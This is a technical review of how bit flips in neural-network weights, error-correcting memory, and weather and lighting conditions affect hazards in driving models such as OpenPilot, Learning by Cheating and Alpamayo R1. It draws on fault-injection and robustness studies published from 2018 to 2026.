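# Fault sensitivity of driving models: how corrupted weights and operating conditions change hazards

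## How a corrupted weight can become a driving hazard

A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a path for a car to follow. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, which the car's computer reads again for every new image. A memory chip stores each weight as a row of 0s and 1s (bits), and a bit flip changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The model usually keeps running after a flip, and most flips make no visible difference to the driving, but a few send the car out of its lane or too close to the vehicle ahead. Fault sensitivity is how much such flips change what the car does. Engineers measure it by fault injection, in which they change a weight on purpose, let the model drive, usually in a simulator, and compare the result with a fault-free run.

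### From camera to steering wheel

Driving software has to work out what is around the car, predict how other road users will move, choose a path and follow it. A modular system gives these jobs to separate programs, which pass each other readable quantities such as the distance to the car ahead or its speed. An end-to-end system uses one network to go from images to a path, or directly to steering and braking. Engineers can look for faults in a modular system by checking the quantities passed between programs, but the numbers inside an end-to-end network have no plain meaning to check.

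In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues injected faults into two different kinds of driving system that recur in this field. One, Learning by Cheating (LBC), is an end-to-end research model that takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and a route planner's command, such as "turn left" or "follow the lane". It outputs five waypoints, which are points on the road ahead that the car should pass through, and a conventional controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking.

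OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that works in more than 250 car models. Its network, Supercombo, takes two camera images and some information about the car's state, including a summary of earlier images. Its outputs include lane lines, road edges, the position of the vehicle ahead and a planned path. Separate planning and control programs use these outputs. OpenPilot also relies on a human driver to supervise and take over when needed, while LBC has no such driver.

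### Why weights change, and why the change lasts

While a model runs, its weights normally sit in DRAM, the computer's main memory, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. Texas Instruments, which makes processors for cars, lists radiation, voltage disturbances, poor signal quality and electromagnetic interference as causes of temporary memory faults. Running chips at low voltage to save power adds to the risk. Hardware also wears out, and *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues) lists ageing among the causes of wrong predictions by neural networks. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, for example with RowHammer, a software technique that disturbs DRAM cells. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei) describes RowHammer as a common way to attack neural networks.

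*The Sun Doesn't Care About Your Flight Schedule* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a flight-computer fault linked to solar radiation led to the grounding of Airbus A320 aircraft in 2025. Cars receive far less radiation than aircraft at cruising height, and the evidence from roads is weaker. Schmedding and colleagues write that temporary faults have contributed to vehicle crashes, citing a 2013 press article about a court case against Toyota. That case concerned conventional throttle software, and the experts in it showed that a bit flip could cause unintended acceleration but did not show that one had.

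Better numbers come from data centres. *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports 72 faults per billion hours of operation for each memory chip from one vendor, and 96 for another. At those rates, a million cars with eight such chips each, all driving for an hour a day, would have roughly 210 to 280 memory faults a year. Only the faults that affect weights matter here, and a small driving model fills only a small part of memory. Cars also use a different type of DRAM and run in harsher surroundings, so this estimate is at best a guide to the order of magnitude.

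How long a bit flip affects the model depends on which data it changes. A network's intermediate results last for a fraction of a second, because the computer overwrites them when it processes the next image. The weights stay in memory while the car is driving, because the software loads them when it starts and afterwards only reads them. As Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a momentary disturbance therefore becomes a lasting corruption of the model. A model that processes 20 images a second would use the corrupted weight 1,200 times in a minute.

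Reloading the weights from storage repairs this kind of damage if the memory cell itself is healthy, but often it may not be. In the server data of Beigi and colleagues, only 39% of faults at one vendor and 28% at the other were probably one-off events. The rest were intermittent or potentially permanent, and these faults can return after a reload.

### One weight, one flipped bit

The size of the damage depends heavily on which bit flips. Many of the experiments on driving models use 32-bit floating point, a format that works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the fraction:

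value = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 equals 1 × 2^(−1), so its sign bit and fraction are 0 and its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight exponent bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127. The 16-bit version of the format has only five exponent bits and subtracts 15 instead of 127, which limits how large a corrupted value can become.

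| Bit that flips in the weight 0.5 | New value, 32-bit | New value, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 | about 0.002 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |

Trained weights are mostly smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is almost always 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies a 32-bit weight by 2^128. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight, sometimes to nearly zero, which a network with millions of other weights may well tolerate.

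In experiments that Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, all the faults classed as unsafe were in exponent bits. They forced single bits in 32-bit weights to 0 or 1 in two networks, one that reads handwritten digits and Tiny YOLO, which finds objects in photographs. They tested only 37 digit images and seven photographs. They also set a fairly high threshold for "unsafe", counting a fault only if the network gave a wrong answer or if its confidence or the location of the main object shifted by more than 5%. A driving model outputs positions in metres, so sign and fraction bits could matter more there than these results suggest.

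Many chips instead store weights as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. The software multiplies each weight by a scaling factor and rounds the result to a whole number from −128 to 127. With a factor of 128, the weight 0.5 becomes 64. Flipping the top bit gives −64, which stands for −0.5, and flipping the next bit gives 0. No single flip can change this weight by more than 1.

The scaling factors are a weak point, though, because each one affects many values at once. Gongye and Fei found that a single flipped bit in a scaling factor could reduce a network's accuracy to random guessing. They also flipped bits throughout a small digit-reading model on an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, and a fifth to a quarter of the bits caused a crash, a frozen device or a serious loss of accuracy. The model's file was only 5.8 kilobytes and held instructions as well as weights, so the proportion would probably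 be much lower in a large driving model.

### How the error travels, and where it can stop

A unit in the network might multiply an input of 0.2 by a weight of 0.5 and add 0.3 from its other inputs, giving a correct output of 0.4. If the weight changes to 0.75, the output becomes 0.45. Flipping the weight's sign gives 0.2, and flipping its top exponent bit gives about 3.4 × 10^37. A convolutional layer, the type that processes images, applies the same weight at every position in the picture, so the error spreads over the whole image.

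If the input is 0 instead of 0.2, the product is 0 whether the weight is 0.5, −0.5 or 1.7 × 10^38, so the fault has no effect. Engineers call this masking. Inputs of 0 are common because many units respond only to particular patterns in the image. Whether a fault stays masked can therefore depend on the weather or the light. For example, a weight that receives only zeros on a dry road at noon might receive large values when headlights reflect off wet asphalt.

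Later layers can also mask a fault. Many networks replace negative results with 0, so if a unit's correct result is −0.9 and the faulty one is −0.85, the next layer receives 0 in both cases. Some layers pass on only the largest of several values, which hides errors in values that remain smaller. LBC has a separate branch for each route command, so a fault in the left-turn branch has no effect while the car is following its lane. OpenPilot uses all its layers for every image, as Schmedding and colleagues note, so it lacks that form of masking. The last layers of Supercombo also offer little protection. They convert internal values directly into distances and speeds, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this carries any earlier distortion through to the output.

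The car can still be safe when the planned path is wrong. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. On a straight road, a path 10 centimetres too far to the right is therefore harmless, but one a metre too far puts the wheels over the line. The controller may smooth out brief errors or limit how sharply the car can steer. OpenPilot's planner hands control back to the driver if it cannot find a workable path, so an absurd output can be less dangerous than a plausible one that is a metre off.

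Safety engineers use separate words for the stages of this chain. The flipped bit is the fault, and a wrong value it causes in a layer or in the path is an error. A wrong output without a software crash or a warning is silent data corruption. A hazard is a dangerous state of the car. Schmedding and colleagues count two hazards: following another vehicle too closely while travelling faster than it, and leaving the lane by more than a set distance at speed. Zhao and colleagues give 2.5 seconds as an example of a minimum gap, which is about 39 metres at 35 miles per hour. An accident is a collision, and whether a hazard leads to one depends partly on luck, such as whether the next lane is empty.

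Because masking can happen at any stage, a fault can be visible in one measurement and masked in another. A flip may move the path by 10 centimetres in a test on recorded images but cause no hazard in a driving test. Tests on recorded images are open-loop, meaning the model's output does not move a car and so does not affect the next image. Any change in the output must therefore come from the fault. These tests are also quick. Ruospo and colleagues needed about a fifth of a second per photograph for Tiny YOLO.

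In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a real or simulated car and so changes the next image. A small steering error can then build up from frame to frame, or the model can steer the car back to the centre. Only a closed-loop test can show which happens, so Zhao and colleagues ran OpenPilot in CARLA, a driving simulator.

### What error-correcting memory changes

In the cases so far, the wrong number has always reached the model. Many car computers have error-correcting memory (ECC) to prevent this. When the computer writes data, it also stores a few check bits calculated from the data. When it reads the data back, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. If one of the 72 bits flips, the hardware uses the mismatch to find and correct it. If two flip, the hardware can detect the error but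 not correct it. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then changes a correct bit, delivers data with four wrong bits, and logs a routine correction.

Buch, an engineer at the memory maker Micron, calculated in *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* (2023) that this version of ECC detects about 71% of all possible multi-bit errors. It detects nearly all errors with an even number of flipped bits, but far fewer of those with an odd number. Buch also estimated that multi-bit errors and errors in finding the right address make up about 30% of the failure rate of a recent memory chip of the kind used in cars. The paper concludes that this version of ECC does not meet the requirements of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

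The server data also support this, though less strongly than they once did. Buch cited an early version of the analysis by Beigi and colleagues, in which half of all faults affected several bits. Beigi and colleagues later found a bug in that analysis, and the corrected share is about 23%. They treat all of these multi-bit faults as uncorrectable by such ECC. At that rate, the imaginary fleet of a million cars would have about 50 to 67 uncorrectable memory faults a year.

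A fault-injection test that flips a single bit represents a computer without working ECC, or a weight that was already wrong when the computer calculated its check bits. Otherwise, ECC would correct the flip before the model received the weight.

On a computer with working ECC, the hazards found in tests with two flips arise only if both flips land in the same block of protected data and the computer keeps running the model with the corrupted weights. Both Schmedding and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues mainly inject two flips at a time, on the grounds that ECC cannot correct them. Schmedding and colleagues put both flips into one weight. Zhao and colleagues choose the two bits from many weights, so the flips can land in different blocks, where ECC would correct each one. ECC cannot correct two flips in the same block, but it does detect them, and the computer can then stop the model or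 reload the weights before the error reaches the steering.

Some data-centre hardware, including the A100 graphics processors in one large research computer, can shut down a program that is using damaged memory. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of that computer's records and found 32 double-bit memory errors across 848 graphics processors. If a car's hardware shut down the driving model in this way, the car would have no path to follow instead of a wrong one, which is also dangerous unless a backup system or a driver takes over.

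It is harder to say how cars protect their memory. NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code* describes a car computer on which ECC is on by default in the safety version of the software and off in the development version. NVIDIA's *Open Items* (2025) states that one developer release of its driving software did not support the handling of ECC errors, although that is not evidence about cars on the road. Prototype boards may lack ECC. A reply on NVIDIA's user forum, titled *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?*, states that only the industrial version of the Jetson AGX Orin has ECC for its main memory. Meng warns in *DDR Inline ECC Error Injection and Validation Guide* that switching ECC on does not show that a system detects, reports and handles memory faults correctly, so engineers also have to test this.

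Three flips are in principle the most worrying case because they can go undetected. Even the common version of ECC catches some of them, so Schmedding and colleagues overstate slightly when they call them undetectable. Newer designs may catch nearly all of them. NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* describes a board with 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, and Buch calculated that a code with those proportions can detect 99.6% of multi-bit errors. A 256-bit block holds eight 32-bit weights, so two or three flips could fall in different weights. Tests that put every flip in the same weight don't cover those cases.

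Several flips in one block usually don't build up one at a time. Some computers continuously scan their memory while running and correct single flips before a second occurs in the same block, which NVIDIA calls patrol scrubbing. A double or triple flip on such a computer is more likely to come from a single event or a defective part.

### The same fault in different conditions

A driving system only has to work within its operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) mentions limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One system might be for motorways in dry weather and another for city streets by day and night. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in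 June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the weather, lighting, roads and traffic each system can handle, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

There are two reasons to doubt that a memory fault is equally dangerous in all driving conditions. Different images produce different values in the network, so a fault that is masked in one scene may not be in another. Ruospo and colleagues found limited evidence of this with Tiny YOLO, where one of seven images, a crowded picture of horses, led to more unsafe faults than the others. Conditions also change how much error the car can tolerate. Zhao and colleagues note that even a small prediction error can lead to a collision when the vehicle ahead is close.

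To test whether the same fault does more harm in some conditions than in others, engineers need to flip the same bits of the same weight in the same model, change only the rain or the light, and also run the fault-free model in each condition. Suppose that the fault-free model leaves its lane in 1% of dry runs and 6% of wet ones, and that the faulty model does so in 11% of dry runs and 16% of wet ones. The fault adds ten percentage points in both conditions, so rain has not made the fault's effect any worse. If the faulty model instead left its lane in 40% of wet runs, the fault would add 34 points in the rain and only ten in the dry, which would be an interaction between the fault and the weather. Without the fault-free model's wet runs, engineers could mistake the rise from 11% to 16% in the first example for an interaction.

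## What weather and lighting do to driving models that have no fault

Driving models make errors in fog and darkness even when their weights are uncorrupted. These errors are the baseline for any fault test, and they differ widely between models and conditions. Most recent measurements come from open-loop tests, in which researchers add fog, rain or darkness to recorded camera images and compare the path the model plans from the edited images with the one it plans from the originals.

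### Small average errors, large changes of path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a driving model that builds on a network trained on images and text. It has 10 billion weights and outputs a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, plus a short explanation, such as that it is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested it on 1,996 recorded driving sequences, first with the original images and then with eight altered versions. Four versions added random noise of increasing strength, two changed the brightness, and two added fog with a visibility of roughly 500 or 100 metres.

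| Images | Average distance from the recorded path | Reasons that changed | Paths that moved by more than about 0.6 m per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Weakest noise | 2.01 m | 18% | 19% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 17% | 18% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 32% | 35% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39% | 52% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 34% | 47% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 53% | 71% |

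Heavy fog and darkness each moved about half of the planned paths noticeably, but barely changed their average distance from the path the recorded car took. Fog added 9 centimetres to that average, and the increase in the dark was small enough to be chance. A path can move from two metres left of the recorded one to two metres right of it without changing the average, so a fault study that reports only this average could miss large changes in behaviour.

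For the last column, Priyadershi and Frtunikj squared the distances between the old and new path at all 64 points, added them up and took the square root. They flagged results above 5 metres and described them as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but a combined figure of 5 metres is typically only about 0.6 metres per point. When the model's stated reason changed, the combined figure averaged 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per point, against 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. Part of that shift may be along the road, which would mean a different speed rather than a different lane.

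Some of the changed explanations were alarming. Under the strongest noise, one changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention, and its wording was as confident as before. The average error grew most where the car had to obey a stop signal (by up to 0.36 metres) or follow another vehicle (by up to 0.34 metres).

Some of the changes may be due to chance. Alpamayo R1 picks its words partly at random, and although Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random seed, a tiny change in the image can still change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. The weakest noise had no measurable effect on the average error but changed 18% of the reasons. Running the original images again with a different seed would show how much the output varies when the images stay the same. Tests of bit flips in such models need the same check, because a harmless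 flip could also change which word the model picks.

### Faster in the dark

A changed path is more worrying if it takes the car closer to someone. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published driving models, using real street images with a pedestrian near the car's path. They made two edited versions of each image, one with the pedestrian erased and one made to look like night by darkening it, weakening its colours and adding a blue tint and some noise. A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images, so the information that mattered for driving was mostly still there.

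In all six models, erasing the pedestrian moved the planned path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the night-style edit did. Yang and colleagues first saw the larger effect of lighting in images from Boston. Before analysing the Singapore images, they predicted that it would hold there too, and it did for all five models in that test.

Three of the six models planned to drive faster in the darkened images: DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%. Their paths also passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian. Darkness can justify slowing down, but not speeding up. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed by 8% and kept 15 centimetres more distance. It is the only one of the six that also uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and so doesn't depend on daylight. LiDAR is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the evidence comes from a single model, whose developers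 also trained it differently from its predecessor. The remaining two, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, changed their speed by 2% or less even without LiDAR.

The models were not reliable on the original images either. Yang and colleagues replayed 246 scenes with the car's speed set to 4 or 8 metres per second and found 787 cases in which a model that could not see the pedestrian would have planned a path within a metre of them. Seeing the pedestrian led to real avoidance in only 15 of those cases. A model can therefore already drive dangerously before a fault is introduced, so the fault may have little safe behaviour to remove.

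### One point lost or nineteen

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, which covers more kinds of weather. The comparison tested driving models on 12,146 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan from 0 to 100. Plans earn points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe time gap, and a plan that causes a collision or leaves the road normally scores zero. The table shows how many points five of the models lost when the researchers altered the images.

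| Model | Score on original images | Half brightness | Fog | Rain | Snow | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 9.1 | 30.3 | 9.7 | 32.6 | 3.5 |

The average loss across fog, rain, snow and overexposure ranges from 1.0 point for Qwen-Drive to 19.0 for AutoVLA, although the two models are only a point apart on the original images. A model's score in clear weather is therefore a weak predictor of its score in snow. When Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models in both conditions, 17 of the 55 pairs changed order.

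An average loss of even one point could mean that every plan became slightly worse, or that about one plan in a hundred now ends in a collision. Small differences between plans can change the score a lot. Fu and colleagues let DriveBase+ plan each scene six times, and in 143 scenes the best and worst plans stayed within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points, for example because one plan went slightly off the road. For hazards, the number of plans that newly fail is therefore more informative than the average loss.

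AutoVLA's planned speed barely changed under the night-style edit of Yang and colleagues, but its NAVSIM score fell nine points at half brightness. The two tests used different scenes and edits, so the results don't contradict each other, but a steady average speed isn't enough to show that a model copes with darkness.

Training can reduce these losses, but mainly for the conditions it covers. Fu and colleagues trained DriveBase+ on blurred and half-brightness images, and it lost only 0.2 points at half brightness but still lost 5.3 points in snow.

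A small loss can also mean that a model makes little use of its cameras. One version of a model called NoRD lost an average of only 2.1 points in the four weather and overexposure tests, but it scored only 76.6 on the original images. When Fu and colleagues replaced every image with plain grey, it lost 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and a smaller version of DriveBase+ lost between 43 and 50. A model like this might also look resistant to faults in its image-processing layers because it makes little use of their output.

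### Looking for the point of failure

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) looked for the strength of weather and lighting effects at which four object detectors stop working. Tests at one or two fixed strengths cannot find that point. Pettersen and Zhu added fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects to 100 photographs, 60 of them from dashcams, in steps of 2.5%. For each photograph, they recorded the first step at which the detector gave the main object a different label or location.

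Faster R-CNN first failed at an average fog strength of about 70%, and the two versions of YOLO, a faster type of detector, at about 60%. Both YOLO versions failed much earlier in snow, at 15% and 19%. Darkness caused few problems until the image was almost black, with average failure points between 88% and 99%.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog. That limit is too high, because an average failure point of 70% means the detector had already failed on many photographs in lighter fog. The failure points also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for two combinations of detector and weather. Pettersen and Zhu tracked only the best-recognised object in each photograph, and the detector would probably miss a partly hidden pedestrian sooner. A safe limit would have to be based on the photographs and objects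 where detection fails first.

### The image and the tyres

Weather changes what a car's cameras record and how well its tyres grip the road. Rain can do both, while fog and darkness mostly affect the image. All the tests so far changed only the image, so a plan that needs hard braking in snow scored as if the road were dry.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a simple formula for the effect of grip:

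stopping distance in metres = v × r / 3.6 + v² / (250 × f)

Here v is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car takes 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The wet value is a slippery case; with a friction of 0.5, which is also within the range given for wet or icy asphalt, the distance is about 32 metres.

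Vassilev and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, tested five stop-sign detectors on a simulated car approaching a sign in CARLA. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the position of the sun, and sometimes partly hid the sign. They required the detectors to reach an average confidence of 75% before the car was too close to stop. The detectors did this easily in clear weather when the sign was fully visible. Fog and a low sun reduced their performance most, and the results of a small trial with a real car were consistent with this. However, the tests used the distance required on a dry road, about 26 metres, in every weather, although on a slippery road the detectors would have had to recognise the sign from about twice as far away.

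CARLA doesn't make this correction automatically. According to *1st. World and client*, a page of the simulator's manual, weather changes affect only visuals, not physics. A car in a CARLA rainstorm therefore brakes and corners as it would in sunshine. CARLA's rain and puddles also affect only the colour camera, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing test scenarios. A simulated LiDAR works as well in a downpour as on a dry day, so any model that uses one seems to perform better than it would in real rain.

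Engineers can set the road grip themselves. CARLA's *How to control vehicle physics* describes a friction setting for each wheel, and CARLA's *How to add friction triggers* explains how to create slippery patches on the road. The manual's example uses wheel settings of 2.5 and 4.5, far above the 0.7 to 0.8 that Vassilev and colleagues give for dry asphalt, so the two scales are evidently different. Engineers can calibrate the setting by braking the simulated car from a known speed and adjusting the friction until the braking distance matches that on a real wet road. Because the image and grip are controlled separately, engineers can also test rain and a slippery road each without the other to see which makes a fault worse.

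### What artificial fog and darkness can show

Researchers can add artificial weather to an image without changing anything else in the scene. A real foggy morning also differs from a clear one in its traffic, its light and the behaviour of other drivers, so researchers can rarely tell which difference caused an error. Artificial weather is particularly useful for fault tests because researchers can test the same bit flip on the same scene with and without fog.

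How far the results apply to real weather depends on the quality of the edit. Fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, and a standard formula describes this:

colour in the image = true colour × t + colour of the fog × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

In this formula, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 10 metres away keeps about 74% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps about 22%. A realistic edit therefore has to account for the distance to every point in the picture. An edit that greys the whole image evenly would hide nearby lane markings too much and distant cars too little.

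Darkness is harder to imitate. Real night scenes contain headlights, street lamps, glare and reflections on wet asphalt, and darkening a daytime image produces none of them. Pettersen and Zhu note that their darkest images left out the light that the car's own headlights would normally cast on the road. Yang and colleagues also made their night-style images by editing daytime ones. They left the LiDAR data unchanged, which is reasonable for darkness but would not be for fog or heavy rain, because water droplets disturb laser pulses too.

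Artificial weather also often lacks a usable scale. Pettersen and Zhu note that 70% fog in their software doesn't correspond to any known visibility in metres, nor a percentage of rain to millimetres per hour. The effect of snow didn't increase smoothly with the setting, since the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step and then partly recovered. A manufacturer can use thresholds from such tests to rank detectors, but not to decide at what visibility a car should stop driving itself.

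Another limitation is that Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered each image independently, whereas a raindrop on a real lens stays in place for many images in a row.

### Two expectations for a faulty model

These results suggest two opposite predictions about what happens when a model with a corrupted weight drives in bad weather.

First, faults matter more because there is less margin for error. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign from 38 metres away at 30 miles per hour. By the formula above, the car has about 12 metres to spare on dry asphalt and 6 on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5. A fault that delays recognition by half a second uses up 6.7 metres, so the car still stops in time on the dry road but passes the sign on the wet one. A CARLA test that changes only the weather setting would miss this effect, because the car would have 12 metres to spare in both cases.

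The second prediction is that faults add little harm because the model already performs so badly. The stop-sign tests may contain an example, with a parked ambulance in place of a fault. In clear weather, an ambulance partly covering the sign delayed confident detection until the car was less than 14 metres away. Adding darkness, fog, rain and cloud reduced that distance only slightly, to 11 or 12 metres. The ambulance seems to have caused most of the delay, but confirming this would require testing an uncovered sign in the same bad weather.

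Arithmetic alone can produce the same pattern. If a fault causes a hazard in 20% of the runs that would otherwise have been safe, it raises the hazard rate by 19 percentage points when the fault-free model fails in 5% of runs, but by only 10 points when that model fails in half of them. The fault would look about half as harmful in bad weather, even though it still affects the same share of otherwise safe runs.

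Both predictions could be right for different faults. A flip that sends the car off the road within seconds will do so in any weather, but one that shifts the path by 30 centimetres may be harmless on a dry afternoon and dangerous on a wet night. Lane-centring experiments from 2026 compare faulty models in daylight, at night and in rain, but how much the conditions matter may also depend on how close the fault-free model already is to failing in each one.

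## Early fault injection in driving software, 2018 to 2022

In the first fault experiments on whole driving systems, between 2018 and 2022, researchers mostly corrupted sensor readings, the values that programs pass to each other, and intermediate results inside networks, rather than the networks' weights. Most of these faults did no harm, and whether a fault caused harm depended heavily on what was happening on the road.

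*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), first presented at a 2018 workshop, described a tool for injecting faults into a neural network that drives in CARLA. The tool could add noise to the network's weights, but the published results covered only faulty sensors and delayed commands.

### Faulty sensors in OpenPilot, 2018

In 2018, OpenPilot kept its distance from the car ahead mainly by radar and used a camera to find the lane. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, corrupted the radar data, the car's speed and steering readings, the camera images, and the lane positions calculated from those images. OpenPilot's own vision software was not public, so they replaced it with a simple lane detector they wrote themselves, and their image results apply to that detector rather than to OpenPilot's network. They fed the detector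 recorded road images, which they shifted sideways as the simulated car moved.

Each run began with the car travelling at 60 miles per hour behind a slower vehicle, which then behaved in one of five ways, such as holding its speed or braking to a stop. The researchers first worked out when each command would be dangerous. Accelerating, for example, is dangerous when the car is less than two or three seconds behind the vehicle ahead and closing in. The test software introduced the fault at such a moment in 5,640 runs and at a random time in another 5,640.

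The dangerous situation arose in 3,678 of the targeted runs, and 35.8% of the faults injected in those runs led to a hazard, compared with 29.0% of randomly timed faults. Rubaiyat and colleagues take this as support for choosing when to inject a fault, but note that it needs more experiments. The evidence is weak because the targeted method caused a hazard in only 23% of all its runs, including those in which the situation never arose. Targeted faults also stopped when the dangerous situation ended, while random ones lasted until the end of the run.

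A comparison of the five traffic situations is more convincing. With random timing, 38.2% of faults caused a hazard when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, but only 22.7% of the same faults did when it slowed down and then sped up again. Hazards without an effective fault must have been very rare, since 980 runs with a type of fault that OpenPilot ignored produced none.

| Corrupted information | Hazards, fault at a dangerous moment | Hazards, fault at a random time |
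|---|---|---|
| Lane positions | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Image with rain | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Image with dirt or snow on the lens | 51.4% | 37.0% |
| Image with falling snow | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Image with fog | 0% | 0.5% |
| Radar, random errors | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Radar, vehicle ahead invisible | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| Distance to vehicle ahead, from camera | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of the faults that took effect. The faults in the last row, wrong distance values from the camera, made no difference because OpenPilot relied on the radar for distance.

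In this study, fog looks harmless and rain disastrous, probably because of how the researchers drew them. They drew rain as up to 10,000 streaks per image on a blurred background, and fog as blurred noise with reduced contrast. The fog took no account of distance, so it didn't hide the far end of the road as real fog does. The researchers also treated rain as a separate fault and never combined it with a faulty radar or steering sensor, so the study cannot show whether a hardware fault is more dangerous in the rain.

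### One fault in the wrong scene, 2019

A table of rules can identify the kind of situation in which a fault is dangerous, but not whether a particular fault would cause a crash at a particular moment. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated this for every camera frame of a simulated drive. They worked with two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV on motorways and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in towns. Their measure of safety was a margin in metres:

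δ = d_safe − d_stop

The safety margin δ is d_safe minus d_stop, where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it would travel before stopping if it braked as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe while δ is above zero both ahead and to the sides, with the edges of the lane counted as obstacles. In one example, a car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (75 miles per hour) when another vehicle moves into its lane, reducing the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, which pushes the margin below zero, and the car crashes. With the original 20 metres, the same fault might have been harmless.

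For every frame, the method asks a counterfactual question: would this safe scene have become unsafe with this fault? A fault f is critical if

δ > 0 and δ after do(f) ≤ 0

The expression do(f) means forcing one variable to its faulty value, such as full throttle or "no obstacle", and letting the effects follow. Simulating every fault would take too long, so Jha and colleagues trained a Bayesian network to predict the outcomes. This kind of model estimates how likely each value of a variable is, based on the variables that influence it. The network's links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the detected objects to the planned commands to the car's movement, over three consecutive time steps. They trained it on data from normal drives and drives with random faults.

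The researchers first recorded each new drive without faults. At each frame, they then set one variable in the model to a faulty value and kept the recorded values of everything it could not affect. The model predicted the car's most likely speed and direction at the next step, and the researchers used these to calculate the new stopping distance. If the margin fell to zero or below, they listed the fault for testing in the full simulator.

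Jha and colleagues considered 41 types of fault in each of 2,400 frames, or 98,400 possible faults per drive. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. The Bayesian network searched three Apollo drives in under four hours and picked out 561 faults. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 of the faults (82%) caused a hazard, defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or drifting more than 80 centimetres from the lane centre. Jha and colleagues reported a speed-up of 3,690 times, excluding the 54 hours of simulation. With those hours included, the search was still at least 250 times faster than exhaustive testing, not counting the runs needed for training.

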